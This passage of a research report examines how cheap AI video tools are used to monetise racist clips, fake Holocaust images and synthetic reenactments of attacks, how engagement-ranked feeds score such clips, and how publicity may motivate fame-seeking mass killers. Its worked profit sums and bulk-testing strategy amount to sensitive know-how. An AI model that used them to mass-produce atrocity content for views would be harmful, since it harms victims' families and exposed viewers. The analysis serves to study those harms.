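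Fazal Rahman, a Pakistani man who lives on such payments, told the BBC that a page with 300,000 followers could earn $1,000 a month if it attracted viewers in Britain, the US and Europe. He estimated that a Western view was worth eight times as much as an Asian one, which gives people in Pakistan a reason to choose subjects that matter to Western viewers. Rahman said he did not make Holocaust images himself, although he used the same Facebook groups as people who did, and he did not know what the word "Holocaust" meant when the reporters first asked him about it.

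### Sales, courses and grown accounts

Users of TikTok Shop, the platform's online store, can list other companies' products and earn a commission on each sale. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) identified 11 accounts with active shop listings that had posted racist AI videos in the previous five months. In one of these videos, which drew nearly 500,000 views, troops fire from a beach towards the water, and a voice tells them to aim at a dinghy. The account that posted it sold iPhone accessories and walkie-talkies. The maker of the most popular video, which had nearly 4 million views and mocked South Asian people arriving by boat, sold energy drinks and air fryer liners.

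The usual commission is up to 20%, or up to $2 on a $10 item. TikTok would pay $2 for 5,000 qualified views at 40 cents per thousand. TikTok confirmed that three of the 11 accounts had made sales, but the amounts are not public. Selling air-fryer liners under a video about migrants suggests that the seller wanted an audience of any kind, though it does not rule out racist beliefs.

Some people sell the account itself. The BBC found Facebook pages that had posed as American fire departments, businesses or influencers before posting fake Holocaust images. Creators wrote publicly that people could buy or rent such pages. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, an earlier AI Forensics study (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), describes a TikTok account that had posted AI crime content and then switched entirely to synthetic advertisements for weight loss. The owner may have planned to gather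 an audience and then sell to it, or may have found later that advertisements paid better.

Accounts can lose their audience when they switch to promoting products. In *Agentic AI Accounts*, Stanusch and colleagues describe two accounts that lost most of their views after they switched to promoting health supplements. Only 12 of the 383 accounts they identified appeared to post advertisements or sponsored content.

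Selling advice was more common. The profiles of 38 accounts linked to AI tools or to paid courses on making viral videos. The account with the fake news broadcasts linked to a site called Yapper, which sells ready-made prompts and displays successful clips as examples. In one, a man massages an elderly woman's neck and then throws her into a wall. Yapper advertises that a video can earn much more than it costs to make, but the company gets its fee whether or not the customer's videos succeed.

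The BBC also found videos that teach people to make history posts with AI. In one, the presenter asks a chatbot for important historical events, and the Holocaust is among the answers. Someone following that advice could start posting about Auschwitz without any prior interest in it.

### The maker's sum

A maker who wants to earn from views can estimate the return on a batch of clips with one formula:

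Expected profit = (number of clips × chance of a hit × views per hit × pay per view) − (number of clips × cost per clip)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone generates 200 clips at 50 cents each, for a total of $100. Four of them (2 per cent) reach a million paid views each, and the rest earn nothing. At 40 cents per thousand views, those four earn $400 each, or $1,600 in total, which leaves a profit of $1,500.

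The maker breaks even when the chance of a hit equals the cost of a clip divided by what a hit earns. In the example, that is 50 cents divided by $400, or one hit in 800 clips (0.125%).

Fifty cents is a low price for a clip that TikTok would pay for. Google charges seven cents per second for its November 2026 model, so fifty cents buys about seven seconds, and a full minute costs $4.20. The table shows how the result changes with the clip's cost if everything else in the example stays the same.

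| How the maker produces the clip | Cost per clip | Hit rate needed to break even | Result for 200 clips with four hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The illustrative example | $0.50 | 0.125% | $1,500 profit |
| One minute at 7 cents per second | $4.20 | 1.05% | $760 profit |
| One minute at 40 cents per second, the price of Google's Veo 3 in late 2025 | $24 | 6% | $3,200 loss |
| An edit by hand, with the work valued at $100 | $100 | 25% | $18,400 loss |

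Making many clips in the hope that a few succeed is profitable only at the lowest production costs in the table. A person who edits by hand needs one clip in four to reach a million paid views, while someone with a cheap generator can make money even if 98 clips in 100 fail.

Posting many clips also reduces the risk of having no hits. If each clip independently has a 2% chance of becoming a hit, someone who posts ten clips has an 82% chance of having none, compared with less than 2% for someone who posts 200.

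Real costs were close to those in the example. Stanusch and colleagues estimated that 10,289 of the videos in their sample cost between $8,100 and $25,800 in total, or roughly $0.80 to $2.50 each, and that the people behind the accounts had spent between $1 and $1,237 per account.

Earnings are hard to estimate. The most-viewed account in the sample drew 98 million views in a month, which would be worth about $39,000 at 40 cents per thousand if every view qualified. But most of the videos were five to eight seconds long, and TikTok pays nothing for videos that short. Only 89 of the 354 accounts had enough followers and views to qualify, and 13% of all the videos could have earned money from the scheme.

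Generators often return several versions of the same scene, and some makers joined these together to reach the one-minute minimum with little extra work. In one video, a 35-second story about a cat rescuing children from a hole plays twice, with different footage each time.

### How makers move toward whatever hits

This strategy is called "brute force", a term for opening a lock by trying every combination. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch and colleagues examined the top 30 TikTok search results for popular hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter of the results contained AI imagery, and accounts that specialise in automated posting had produced more than 80% of it. History had more AI imagery than any other topic.

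The chance of a hit is the part of the calculation that a maker knows least about, but clips are cheap enough to test it. Suppose a maker tries five subjects with 20 clips each. At 50 cents a clip, each subject costs $10 to test. If an average of one clip in 20 on a subject becomes a hit, 20 clips will produce at least one hit about 64% of the time. If only one in 200 does, the figure is about 10%. The maker can drop the subjects that fail and make more clips about the others, without caring about any of them.

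Stanusch and colleagues saw people open new accounts to copy a format once it spread, whether the format was trivial or hateful. Eight accounts specialised in a joke format about Jews claiming other people's land, and some of the videos turned into openly antisemitic caricature.

Accounts that posted more did not get many more views. The correlation between uploads and views was weak (0.20), and none of the ten accounts with the most uploads was among the ten most viewed. Only 1 of one account's 187 videos passed 10,000 views, while 119 of another's 136 did. The chance of a hit therefore depends heavily on the account and its format, and the 2% in the example should not be read as typical. The sample also over-represents successful accounts, because the researchers found accounts through TikTok's recommendations.

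Shocking material was not the best-paying subject either. The most-viewed accounts mostly posted animals, toddlers, cartoons and sensational stories. This weakens the idea that money pushes people toward massacres in particular, since a maker who cares only about views usually has better options. An attack may change that for a few days, because many people search for it and TikTok pays more for videos on subjects people search for.

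During the 2025 Texas floods, a TikTok account that had mostly drawn little engagement posted a compilation with AI footage of missing girls. EBU reported that the video had more than 350,000 views a day later. The account followed up on that success, and within three days of the flood it had posted four such compilations. The last one included the claim that two of the missing girls had been found alive in a tree, a story that a local newspaper had already retracted as untrue.

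Harrison Dupré reports that the people who altered arrest footage in 2026 placed the fake groping scenes in front of longer, real videos of the arrests, apparently to get viewers to watch to the end. A post made this way could run past one minute with only a few seconds of AI video. But the real footage seems to come from reality television, so the posts might fail TikTok's originality test. There is no record of any payment.

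The fake Holocaust images come closest to a paid synthetic reenactment because they depict a real atrocity and some show real people. AAP's *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* describes AI images that show an Australian survivor as a child. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, found posts that used AI to alter the Auschwitz museum's published photographs of victims.

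Most of these pictures are sentimental, such as one of a prisoner playing a violin and another of lovers meeting at a fence. They show that people who want money will use mass murder as material, but not that glorifying a mass murderer pays, because they exploit the victims without praising the killers. Some pages posted more than 50 times a day. Meta told the BBC that the images did not break its content rules, but it removed the pages for impersonation and for trading in pages.

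### Followers, requests and standing

A clip that earns no money may still be worth making. TikTok's payment scheme requires an account to have at least 10,000 followers. A seven-second reenactment cannot qualify for payment, but it can attract the followers an account needs to earn money from longer videos later. In the AI Forensics sample, accounts that posted more tended to gain more followers, with a correlation of 0.57.

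People also value attention for its own sake, and the same calculation applies to them if we replace the pay per view with whatever a view or a like is worth to the maker. The time and money a clip takes then matter most. A few dozen likes may not have seemed worth an evening spent on a fan edit, but almost any response is enough when a clip costs a few cents or nothing.

That seems to be the position of most makers in the fandom, who are motivated by a mixture of affection, humour, belief and a wish for status. A commenter who asks for a dancing video of a particular killer promises the maker at least one viewer. The maker may value that commenter's thanks more than the $2 that TikTok would pay for 5,000 views.

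### When many makers compete

The maker's sum treats the chance of a hit as fixed, but other people are running the same sum and competing for the same viewers. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, modelled this competition as a game. Every creator makes one item and decides how much to spend on quality, which viewers like, and on "gaming tricks", which raise engagement but make the item less pleasant. A sensational title is an example of a trick. In the simplest version of the game:

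- Engagement = quality + tricks
- Viewer's benefit = quality − (tricks ÷ tolerance) + baseline
- Creator's cost = quality + (γ × tricks)

Baseline is the benefit a viewer gets from an item that took no effort, and tolerance measures how little the viewer minds tricks. The symbol γ (gamma) is the effort that tricks take relative to quality, and it lies between 0 and 1, so tricks always take less effort. The platform recommends the item with the most engagement among those that give the viewer a benefit of zero or more, because the viewer would skip the others. The creator of the recommended item earns 1, and every creator's effort is subtracted from their earnings. Immorlica and colleagues then looked for an equilibrium, in which no creator could do better by changing strategy alone.

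Tricks raise engagement with less effort than quality does, so creators who compete for a viewer add as many as that viewer will accept. With a baseline of 1, an item of no quality can contain one unit of tricks if the viewer's tolerance is 1, and five if it is 5. To add more, the creator has to improve the quality. The model therefore predicts that the items with the most tricks will also have high quality, so a polished clip may well be manipulative.

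Immorlica and colleagues checked this prediction with survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, who rated tweets in their feeds by how angry each author seemed. Angrier tweets had more likes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. The test is also indirect, because it uses likes as the measure of quality, and people may like a tweet because it is angry.

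In the model, if viewers are all alike and the baseline benefit is above zero, ranking by engagement leaves them worse off than random recommendations would. Random recommendations give creators no reason to use tricks, so viewers keep the baseline benefit. Under engagement ranking, if tricks are free, creators add them until the benefit falls to zero. When viewers differ in tolerance, engagement ranking can leave them better or worse off.

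In the model, if all viewers are alike, the average quality of what they watch falls as tricks become harder to produce, because creators then spend more of their effort on tricks. So cheap video generators do not necessarily lower the quality of a feed, though the model leaves out that they also make quality easier to produce.

Competition also removes the profit. Immorlica and colleagues solve a version in which the platform ranks by quality alone. If viewers will accept an item that took no effort, a creator's chance of winning the recommendation equals the item's cost, so the expected profit is zero. Something similar probably happens to makers of AI clips. As more people copy a successful format, each clip's chance of a hit falls towards the break-even rate, which in the example is one in 800. Cheap generation would then produce many clips but very little profit for the average maker,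 while the people who sell tools and courses still collect their fees.

Immorlica and colleagues assume that every viewer dislikes tricks, which limits how many a creator can use. That assumption fits reenactments less well. People who admire a killer watch the clip because the killer is in it, and they see quality in the shocking content that a stranger would only tolerate. A maker who serves that audience has no reason to hold back. The model also leaves out everyone outside the platform, so a clip that hurts a victim's family doesn't reduce any player's payoff.

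## How feeds ranked by engagement choose what spreads

A maker's profit depends on the chance that a clip becomes a hit, and on a large platform the feed strongly affects that chance. Platforms earn most of their revenue from advertising, as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains, so they gain from showing people whatever keeps them watching. An engagement-ranked feed serves this aim by using software to calculate what is likely to keep each viewer watching.

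### From upload to screen

X has published an outline of its For You feed. That outline and a guide by dicemanorama (2026) to the code X released in May 2026 describe a sequence of steps:

1. The system collects candidates. Some are posts from accounts the viewer follows, and others come from across the whole platform.
2. Filters discard duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen, posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted, and posts containing words the viewer has muted.
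3. A model predicts the probability that this viewer will take each of 19 actions on each remaining post, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it.
4. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to give the post a score.
5. If one author has several posts among the candidates, the system lowers the scores of the later ones, so that a single account doesn't fill the screen.

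Platforms run separate checks for material that breaks their rules, including graphic violence. If a reenactment passes those checks, the feed scores it the same way as any other post.

A new clip has no record of engagement, so it is hard to predict how viewers will respond to it. Short-video apps commonly deal with this by showing the clip to a small trial audience and releasing it more widely if those people respond well. Luck plays a large part at this stage. Suppose an app tries each clip on 500 people and releases it to 10,000 more if at least 20 of them comment. A clip that 3.5% of viewers would comment on gets 17 or 18 comments on average, but it has about a 30% chance of reaching 20. Someone who posts ten near-identical clips to ten separate trial audiences has about a 97% chance that at least one passes, which is another reason why posting in bulk can work.

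The trial audience is also unlikely to be typical. If the app picks viewers by what they have watched before, a clip of a dancing school shooter will go first to people who have watched similar clips, and many of them will watch to the end. The clip may then stop spreading because a wider audience is less interested. That would fit the few thousand views that the romantic clips of killers drew, though nobody outside the platforms has the data to check.

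### The formula and a worked comparison

The scoring step fits on one line:

Score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability of that action)

The platform chooses the weights, and they can matter more than the predictions. When Twitter (now X) released its code in 2023, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered 75, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that Twitter changed the file soon after releasing it and that platforms adjust such weights often, so those numbers are out of date. It also found that negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested", carried a high weight.

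The table compares two videos for one viewer, using weights and probabilities invented for illustration. The first shows firefighters rescuing a dog, and most people who see it are pleased. The second restages a real school shooting.

| Action | Weight | Dog rescue: probability | Dog rescue: points | Restaged attack: probability | Restaged attack: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch to the end | 2 | 40% | 0.80 | 65% | 1.30 |
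| Like | 1 | 12% | 0.12 | 3% | 0.03 |
| Comment | 8 | 0.5% | 0.04 | 4% | 0.32 |
| Share | 4 | 1% | 0.04 | 2% | 0.08 |
| Tap "not interested" | −20 | 0.1% | −0.02 | 1% | −0.20 |
| Score | | | 0.98 | | 1.53 |

The restaged attack scores much higher than the dog video, although the viewer is four times as likely to like the dog video and ten times as likely to mark the attack "not interested." Most of the attack's lead comes from viewers who watch to the end to see what happens, and much of the rest comes from people who argue in the comments. Cutting the weight of a comment from 8 to 1 would not change the order, because the attack would still lead by 1.25 to about 0.95. The platform would have to raise the penalty for "not interested" from 20 to about 81 for the two videos to score equally.

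The result also depends on the viewer. If this viewer were 5% likely to tap "not interested" and nothing else changed, the attack clip would score 0.73 and lose. A feed can therefore show the clip repeatedly to one person and never to their neighbour, who may not know the genre exists.

### Why behaviour does not reveal approval

The model learns from records of what people did. A record might show that a viewer watched 14 seconds of a 15-second clip and left a comment, but not why. A fan who admires the attacker, a parent who can't believe what they are seeing and a former pupil who recognises the school may all watch to the end and produce the same record. The model can predict that people will keep watching without any information about whether they are glad they did.

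Comments have the same problem. One person writes that the clip is disgusting, another asks which attack it shows, and another requests a different killer. If the ranking counts comments regardless of content, all three raise the clip's score.

A 2021 analysis of politicians' tweets suggests that scorn can work this way in practice. Researchers at New York University took a 10% sample of Twitter and scored each tweet by a member of Congress with this formula:

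Ratio = (quote tweets + replies − retweets) ÷ (quote tweets + replies + retweets)

A high ratio usually means that people are mocking a tweet instead of passing it on. The two members with the highest typical ratios were Democratic senators who had often blocked their own party's plans, and the next 18 were Republicans. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021) suggests that this mockery may explain why Twitter's feed gave conservative politicians extra reach, but adds that the data do not prove it. If the explanation is right, users who quoted a politician to mock him increased his reach. People who share a clip of a dancing killer to condemn it may also be helping it spread.

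Platforms get some evidence of dislike when viewers block an account, report a post or tap "not interested". But someone who is appalled and keeps watching leaves mostly positive signals. Platforms could address this directly by asking people what they want to see, but they rarely do.

### How researchers measure amplification

To measure amplification against a chronological baseline, researchers need two groups of people who differ only in how their feed is ordered. Twitter had such groups. When it began to personalise its home feed in 2016, it left a random 1% of users worldwide on the old one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed with the newest first. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared those users with a 4% sample of everyone else. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter. Their measure amounts to this:

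Amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the item ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw it) − 1

A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. If 3% of people on the ranked feed see a tweet and 2% of people on the chronological feed do, its amplification is 50%. A negative figure means ranking reduced the tweet's reach.

They applied the measure to 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party. In six countries, it favoured the main right-wing party over the main left-wing one. In Canada, for example, it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. But far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country. This is evidence against the common belief that ranking always favours extremes, though findings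 about legislators may not apply to anonymous accounts that post murder videos.

Huszár and colleagues got a different result when they looked at politicians one by one. Individual amplification ranged from below zero to 400% and had no detectable relationship with party. Both results can be true because a group's total reach depends on how much its members' audiences overlap. Ten accounts that each reach 1% of users will together reach 1% if they all reach the same people, and 10% if they all reach different people. Similarly, a feed might give each synthetic reenactment only ordinary reach and still spread the genre widely by showing each clip to different viewers.

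Their figures are probably too low, as they point out. People on the chronological feed still saw tweets that the ranked feed had helped to spread, because users they followed had retweeted them, and this narrowed the gap between the groups.

A chronological baseline works less well for TikTok, where people mostly watch videos from accounts they don't follow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* argues that any measure of amplification has to specify the algorithm and the neutral baseline it is compared with. Suppose an account with 200 followers posts a clip that reaches a million people. Compared with a chronological feed of followed accounts, its amplification is at least 499,900%. A kitten video from an account of the same size could get the same figure, which would show only that TikTok recommends videos from strangers. A more useful baseline would be the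 reach of other videos from accounts of similar size, or what people choose when asked.

### Experiments on ranked feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranked feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated each tweet in the mixed set without being told where it came from.

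Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger than tweets from the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the chronological tweets typically differed from one another). Among political tweets alone, the gap was 0.75. Ranked tweets were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

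Participants said they wanted to see the tweets ranked by engagement slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to what people want in general, but a poor one on subjects that make them angry.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each participant said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed. But it was less hostile mostly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So ranking by what people say they want would not reliably get rid of glorification, because a fan who asks for more videos of a killer would get them.

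The audit compared feeds at one moment, so it could not show how ranking affects people over time. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered real feeds and measured the effect. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X, in the summer before the 2024 US election. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed for ten days and reordered the treatment groups' feeds for the last seven.

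A language model identified posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for partisan violence. Before the intervention, such posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. In one treatment group they were moved far down the feed, and in the other more of them were added. Moving them down warmed people's feelings towards the opposing party by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. Adding more cooled those feelings by 2.5 points and made people report more anger and sadness while they scrolled. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

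This is good evidence that the order of a feed can change how people feel within a week. In the 2024 version of the study, however, hostile political posts did not draw more engagement than moderate ones, which is evidence against the idea that hostile material always spreads best. Reordering the feed also did not detectably change how often people liked or reposted. The restaged attack in the worked comparison ranks higher because of the probabilities chosen for it, and a real clip might bore or repel people instead.

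A feed can also change what people see after they stop using it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and paid them to stay on it. People who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed used X more and shifted 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. People who moved the other way showed no comparable change. Gauthier and colleagues trace part of this difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed led some users to follow conservative activists, and those users kept following the activists after they switched it off.

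The same could happen to someone who discovers the True Crime Community through one recommended clip. If they follow the account that posted it, later clips will reach them even on a chronological feed. A chronological baseline is also never completely neutral, because ranked feeds have influenced which accounts people follow.

Ranking also affects how unevenly attention spreads, which matters to makers who depend on a few hits. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed and estimated that people would retweet slightly less, by an average of 1.5 retweets per user. They would also spread their retweets more evenly over the accounts they already followed, instead of concentrating on those that similar users favoured. The simulated results varied from month to month, and engagement rose in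 about a third of the runs.

Platforms could change the ranking without losing much of their audience. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared three feeds: one ranked by engagement, one in chronological order, and one that reduced the reach of the most prolific posters and of posts likely to be toxic. With the third feed, people saw fewer toxic posts and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

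In a larger test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tried five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Hostility between parties fell slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, and slightly more on X. The rankings had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence, the outcome closest to this report's subject. But none of them targeted violent material, and so few people support violence that even a large effect on a few of them might not show up in the average.

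### How much viewers choose for themselves

Some people look for violent clips themselves, so feeds are not the only reason people see them. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) explains why counting clicks on recommendations overstates a recommender's effect. Someone shopping online for winter gloves may click on a recommended hat, but they might have searched for a hat anyway. Likewise, a Columbine fan who watches a recommended clip about the shooting might have found one without the recommendation.

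Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, found a way to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from the effect of users' own choices. From the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, they picked 125 people's YouTube histories, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each account. Then one account kept watching what the real person had watched, while the other three followed simple rules, such as always playing the first video YouTube suggested.

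The accounts that followed YouTube's suggestions watched less partisan videos than the real people did, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In another test, an account that switched from far-right to moderate videos stopped getting far-right suggestions in the sidebar within about 30 videos, though the homepage took longer to change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its system in 2019, people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch.

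This finding matters for reenactments because the fandom was collecting material about killers on Tumblr long before TikTok's feed could recommend any. Committed fans would probably find the clips however they were ranked. But the real viewers on YouTube chose videos from a list, whereas TikTok's feed supplies the next clip when a user swipes. TikTok users still influence the feed through what they watch, but they have fewer chances to refuse a video before it starts.

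A study that measures the average video can also miss rare ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one recommendation in 10,000 is a synthetic reenactment. Someone who watches 200 clips a day would see one about every 50 days, too rarely to noticeably change the average of what they watched. Across 100 million such users, the feed would still show reenactments two million times a day.

The other main evidence that feeds matter less than critics claim comes from experiments during the 2020 US election, when academic researchers working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. People used the platforms less and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected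 no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Other experiments in the project removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources, and also had no detectable effect on attitudes.

These results do little to weaken the claim that ranking spreads material. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, a summary from one of the universities involved, says that algorithms are extremely influential in what people see. People's opinions did not change, at least within three months. The chronological feed also showed people more content from untrustworthy sources, so returning to it would not necessarily clean up a feed.

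The comparison may also have made ranking look less harmful than it normally is, because Meta changed Facebook's normal feed while the experiment was running. In November 2020, the company made 63 emergency changes to push down unreliable news about the election. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated that the changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, as Courthouse News reported. The participants who kept the ranked feed were therefore using a safer version than usual.

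### What carries over to clips of attacks

Nobody appears to have published an audit that measures how much a feed amplifies synthetic reenactments, or any other material about real attacks. No 2026 study seems to compare the reach of AI-generated video under different rankings. AI Forensics counted AI imagery in TikTok search results, which shows what people find when they search. The campaign group Ekō tested what appeared in the feed of OpenAI's Sora app, but not how much ranking amplified it.

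Outside researchers can test what a feed shows to users of different ages. For *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 videos, classified them as harmful or not, and ran automated accounts that posed as teenagers and adults. Their preliminary results show little difference between what the two groups of accounts saw. This suggests that age may do little to protect teenagers in a fandom made up mostly of minors and young adults. But the study did not separate footage or imitations of attacks from other harmful videos.

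*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) also used simulated accounts to study TikTok's recommendations about mental health. Such results can go out of date quickly because platforms change their systems, and *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) warns that many audits are hard to reproduce.

Outsiders cannot randomly assign real TikTok users to different feeds without the platform's help. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) concludes that audits without random assignment can describe what a feed distributes but should report only correlations. It also criticises an earlier audit for treating 318 videos as independent when several could come from one account and the accounts had very different follower counts. An audit of reenactments could easily have the same flaw, since a few prolific accounts may supply much of a sample.

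The scoring method is the finding on political posts that applies most safely to reenactments, because it isn't specific to politics. Milli and colleagues cite a December 2021 report that TikTok predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. A reenactment could do well on such a system if people kept watching to see how the story ended, even if few of them enjoyed it.

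Ranked feeds probably also change who sees the clips. Experiments on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram that compared a ranked feed with a chronological one all found differences in what people saw. Ranking may add little for people who already follow fan accounts, and the YouTube results suggest that it could even reduce the clips' share of what they watch. It probably makes the most difference to people who have never heard of the fandom, because a recommendation is one of the few ways they would come across a clip of a dancing killer.

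The size of that difference is unknown, and so is its direction for any particular kind of clip. The amplification of angry tweets is only a loose guide to how far a romantic clip about a school shooter would spread, since the clip may appeal to a narrow audience and bore everyone else. Many strangers may watch a restaged killing to the end, and many of them may also report it, so its reach would depend on how heavily the platform weights reports.

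TikTok or X could find out whether ranking by engagement spreads synthetic reenactments by using an experimental design that Twitter once used. The company would stop using engagement to choose clips for a random group of users, then count how many reenactments reach them compared with everyone else. It would need to report the result for each clip and for the genre as a whole, and separately for people who had never watched a reenactment before.

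## How publicity for one attacker can influence the next

Researchers have proposed three ways publicity for an attacker could influence one of the few viewers at risk of violence. The person may imitate an act that seemed to bring rewards, may want the same fame, or may already want to hurt people and learn a way to do it from the story. These ideas come from studies of news coverage and attackers' own words, not AI clips.

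### Imitation

Even clear evidence of contagion would not explain why one person copies another. Meindl and Ivy (2017), in *Mass shootings*, suggest that the explanation is generalised imitation, a habit of copying that extends to acts for which the person has never been rewarded. A child whose parents praise her for copying a clap and a wave will soon copy a new gesture that nobody has praised. Someone could likewise copy an attack without ever having gained anything from violence.

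In *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting*, Meindl, Ivy and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers who want fame learn what an attack brings by seeing what happened to others. They cannot learn it through repeated rewards, because they attack once and then die or go to prison. Coverage can convince such a person that an attack almost guarantees immediate, lasting attention, and that getting attention this way takes far less skill than getting it through sport or music. Seeing that killing brings attention and not killing brings none, the person may also infer that killing more people brings more, even if nobody has said so.

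Publicity for one attacker could influence the next long before an attack. Meindl and Ivy (2018), in *Reducing Media-Induced Mass Killings*, treat a mass killing as the end of a sequence of thoughts and actions that media reports influence. Their theory implies that imitation should increase when attackers appear to gain something and decrease when they don't. The argument is still conceptual, but Meindl and colleagues suggest that researchers could study it by examining what encourages people to threaten violence, since threats are much more common than attacks and may serve the same purpose.

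### Fame

Some attackers have said outright that they wanted to be famous. In *Fame-Seeking Rampage Shooters*, Lankford (2016) searched suicide notes, manifestos, videos, official reports and earlier research for such statements and found 24 such attackers between 1966 and 2015, 18 of them in the United States. Some have also contacted journalists. The man who attacked the Orlando nightclub in 2016 phoned a television station during the attack and checked social media to see whether he had "gone viral", according to Lankford and Madfis in *Don’t Name Them, Don’t Show Them, But Report Everything Else*.

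Lankford compared the 18 American fame-seekers with 201 other American shooters. The fame-seekers were about 20 years old on average, and the others were 35. The fame-seekers killed an average of 7.2 people and wounded 8.0, while the others killed 3.0 and wounded 3.9. A desire for attention would give fame-seekers a reason to kill more, because newspapers cover deadlier attacks more heavily. The man who attacked Umpqua Community College in Oregon in 2015 wrote that killing more people seemed to bring more attention.

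The real gap is probably smaller. Police and journalists investigate the deadliest attacks most thoroughly, so they are more likely to discover that those attackers wanted fame. A few very deadly attacks can also raise the average of a group of 18. Some of the evidence of motive is ambiguous. One of the 18, who attacked a school in 1997, wrote that his act "was not a cry for attention", but also that the day would go down in history.

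A teenager who attacked a school in Bethel, Alaska, in 1997 said he had planned only to kill himself until a friend told him that killing others would make him famous. If that is true, the prospect of fame helped turn a planned suicide into murder. But he gave this explanation after the attack and had an obvious reason to blame someone else.

Lankford predicted that fame-seekers would become more common, try to kill more people than earlier attackers, and find new ways to get attention. *Fame-seeking mass shooters diversify their attacks to gain attention, study suggests* (Dolan, 2023) reports later research consistent with the last prediction. The evidence that fame-seekers became more common is weaker. Lankford's list has seven from the 1990s and 15 from 2000 to 2015, but attackers in the later period could leave far more writing and video online, which may have made their desire for fame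 easier to identify.

### What the coverage was worth

Lankford's *Do the Media Unintentionally Make Mass Killers Into Celebrities?* (2018) estimated the advertising value of the coverage that followed seven mass killings between 2013 and 2016. The media-tracking company mediaQuant counted mentions of the attackers' names in more than 100,000 English-language sources and weighted them by prominence, reach and advertising rates. Through March 2017, the total was about $75 million. The younger Boston Marathon bomber accounted for more than $38 million, the Charleston church attacker for more than $17 million and the Orlando attacker for more than $10 million. Coverage of the other four attacks was worth less than $10 million combined.

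| Group | Mean value per person per month | Median value per person per month |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrators of seven mass killings, from the attack onwards | $480,592 | $178,397 |
| 350 television and film performers | $546,729 | $201,119 |
| 256 professional athletes | $246,328 | $66,020 |

The performers and athletes were among the most famous 2–3% of their professions. In the month of his attack, the Boston bomber ranked second among 607 names, the Orlando attacker tenth and the Charleston attacker fifteenth. The Umpqua attacker, who had written about being in the limelight, ranked 253rd.

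These figures overstate how famous mass killers usually become. Lankford chose attacks that were unusually deadly or already discussed as examples of fame-seeking, and some mass killings never reach the national press. The monthly averages also exaggerate the killers' fame relative to the celebrities', because the killers' averages begin with the attack, when interest is highest, while the celebrities' averages include their quiet months. Roughly half of the Orlando attacker's total came in the first month.

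The advertising value of the coverage doesn't measure admiration for the killers, and most of the coverage presumably condemned them. But the theory of fame-seeking depends more on what a potential attacker believes about fame than on how much a typical killer receives. A few famous cases may be enough to create the belief that an attack brings fame.

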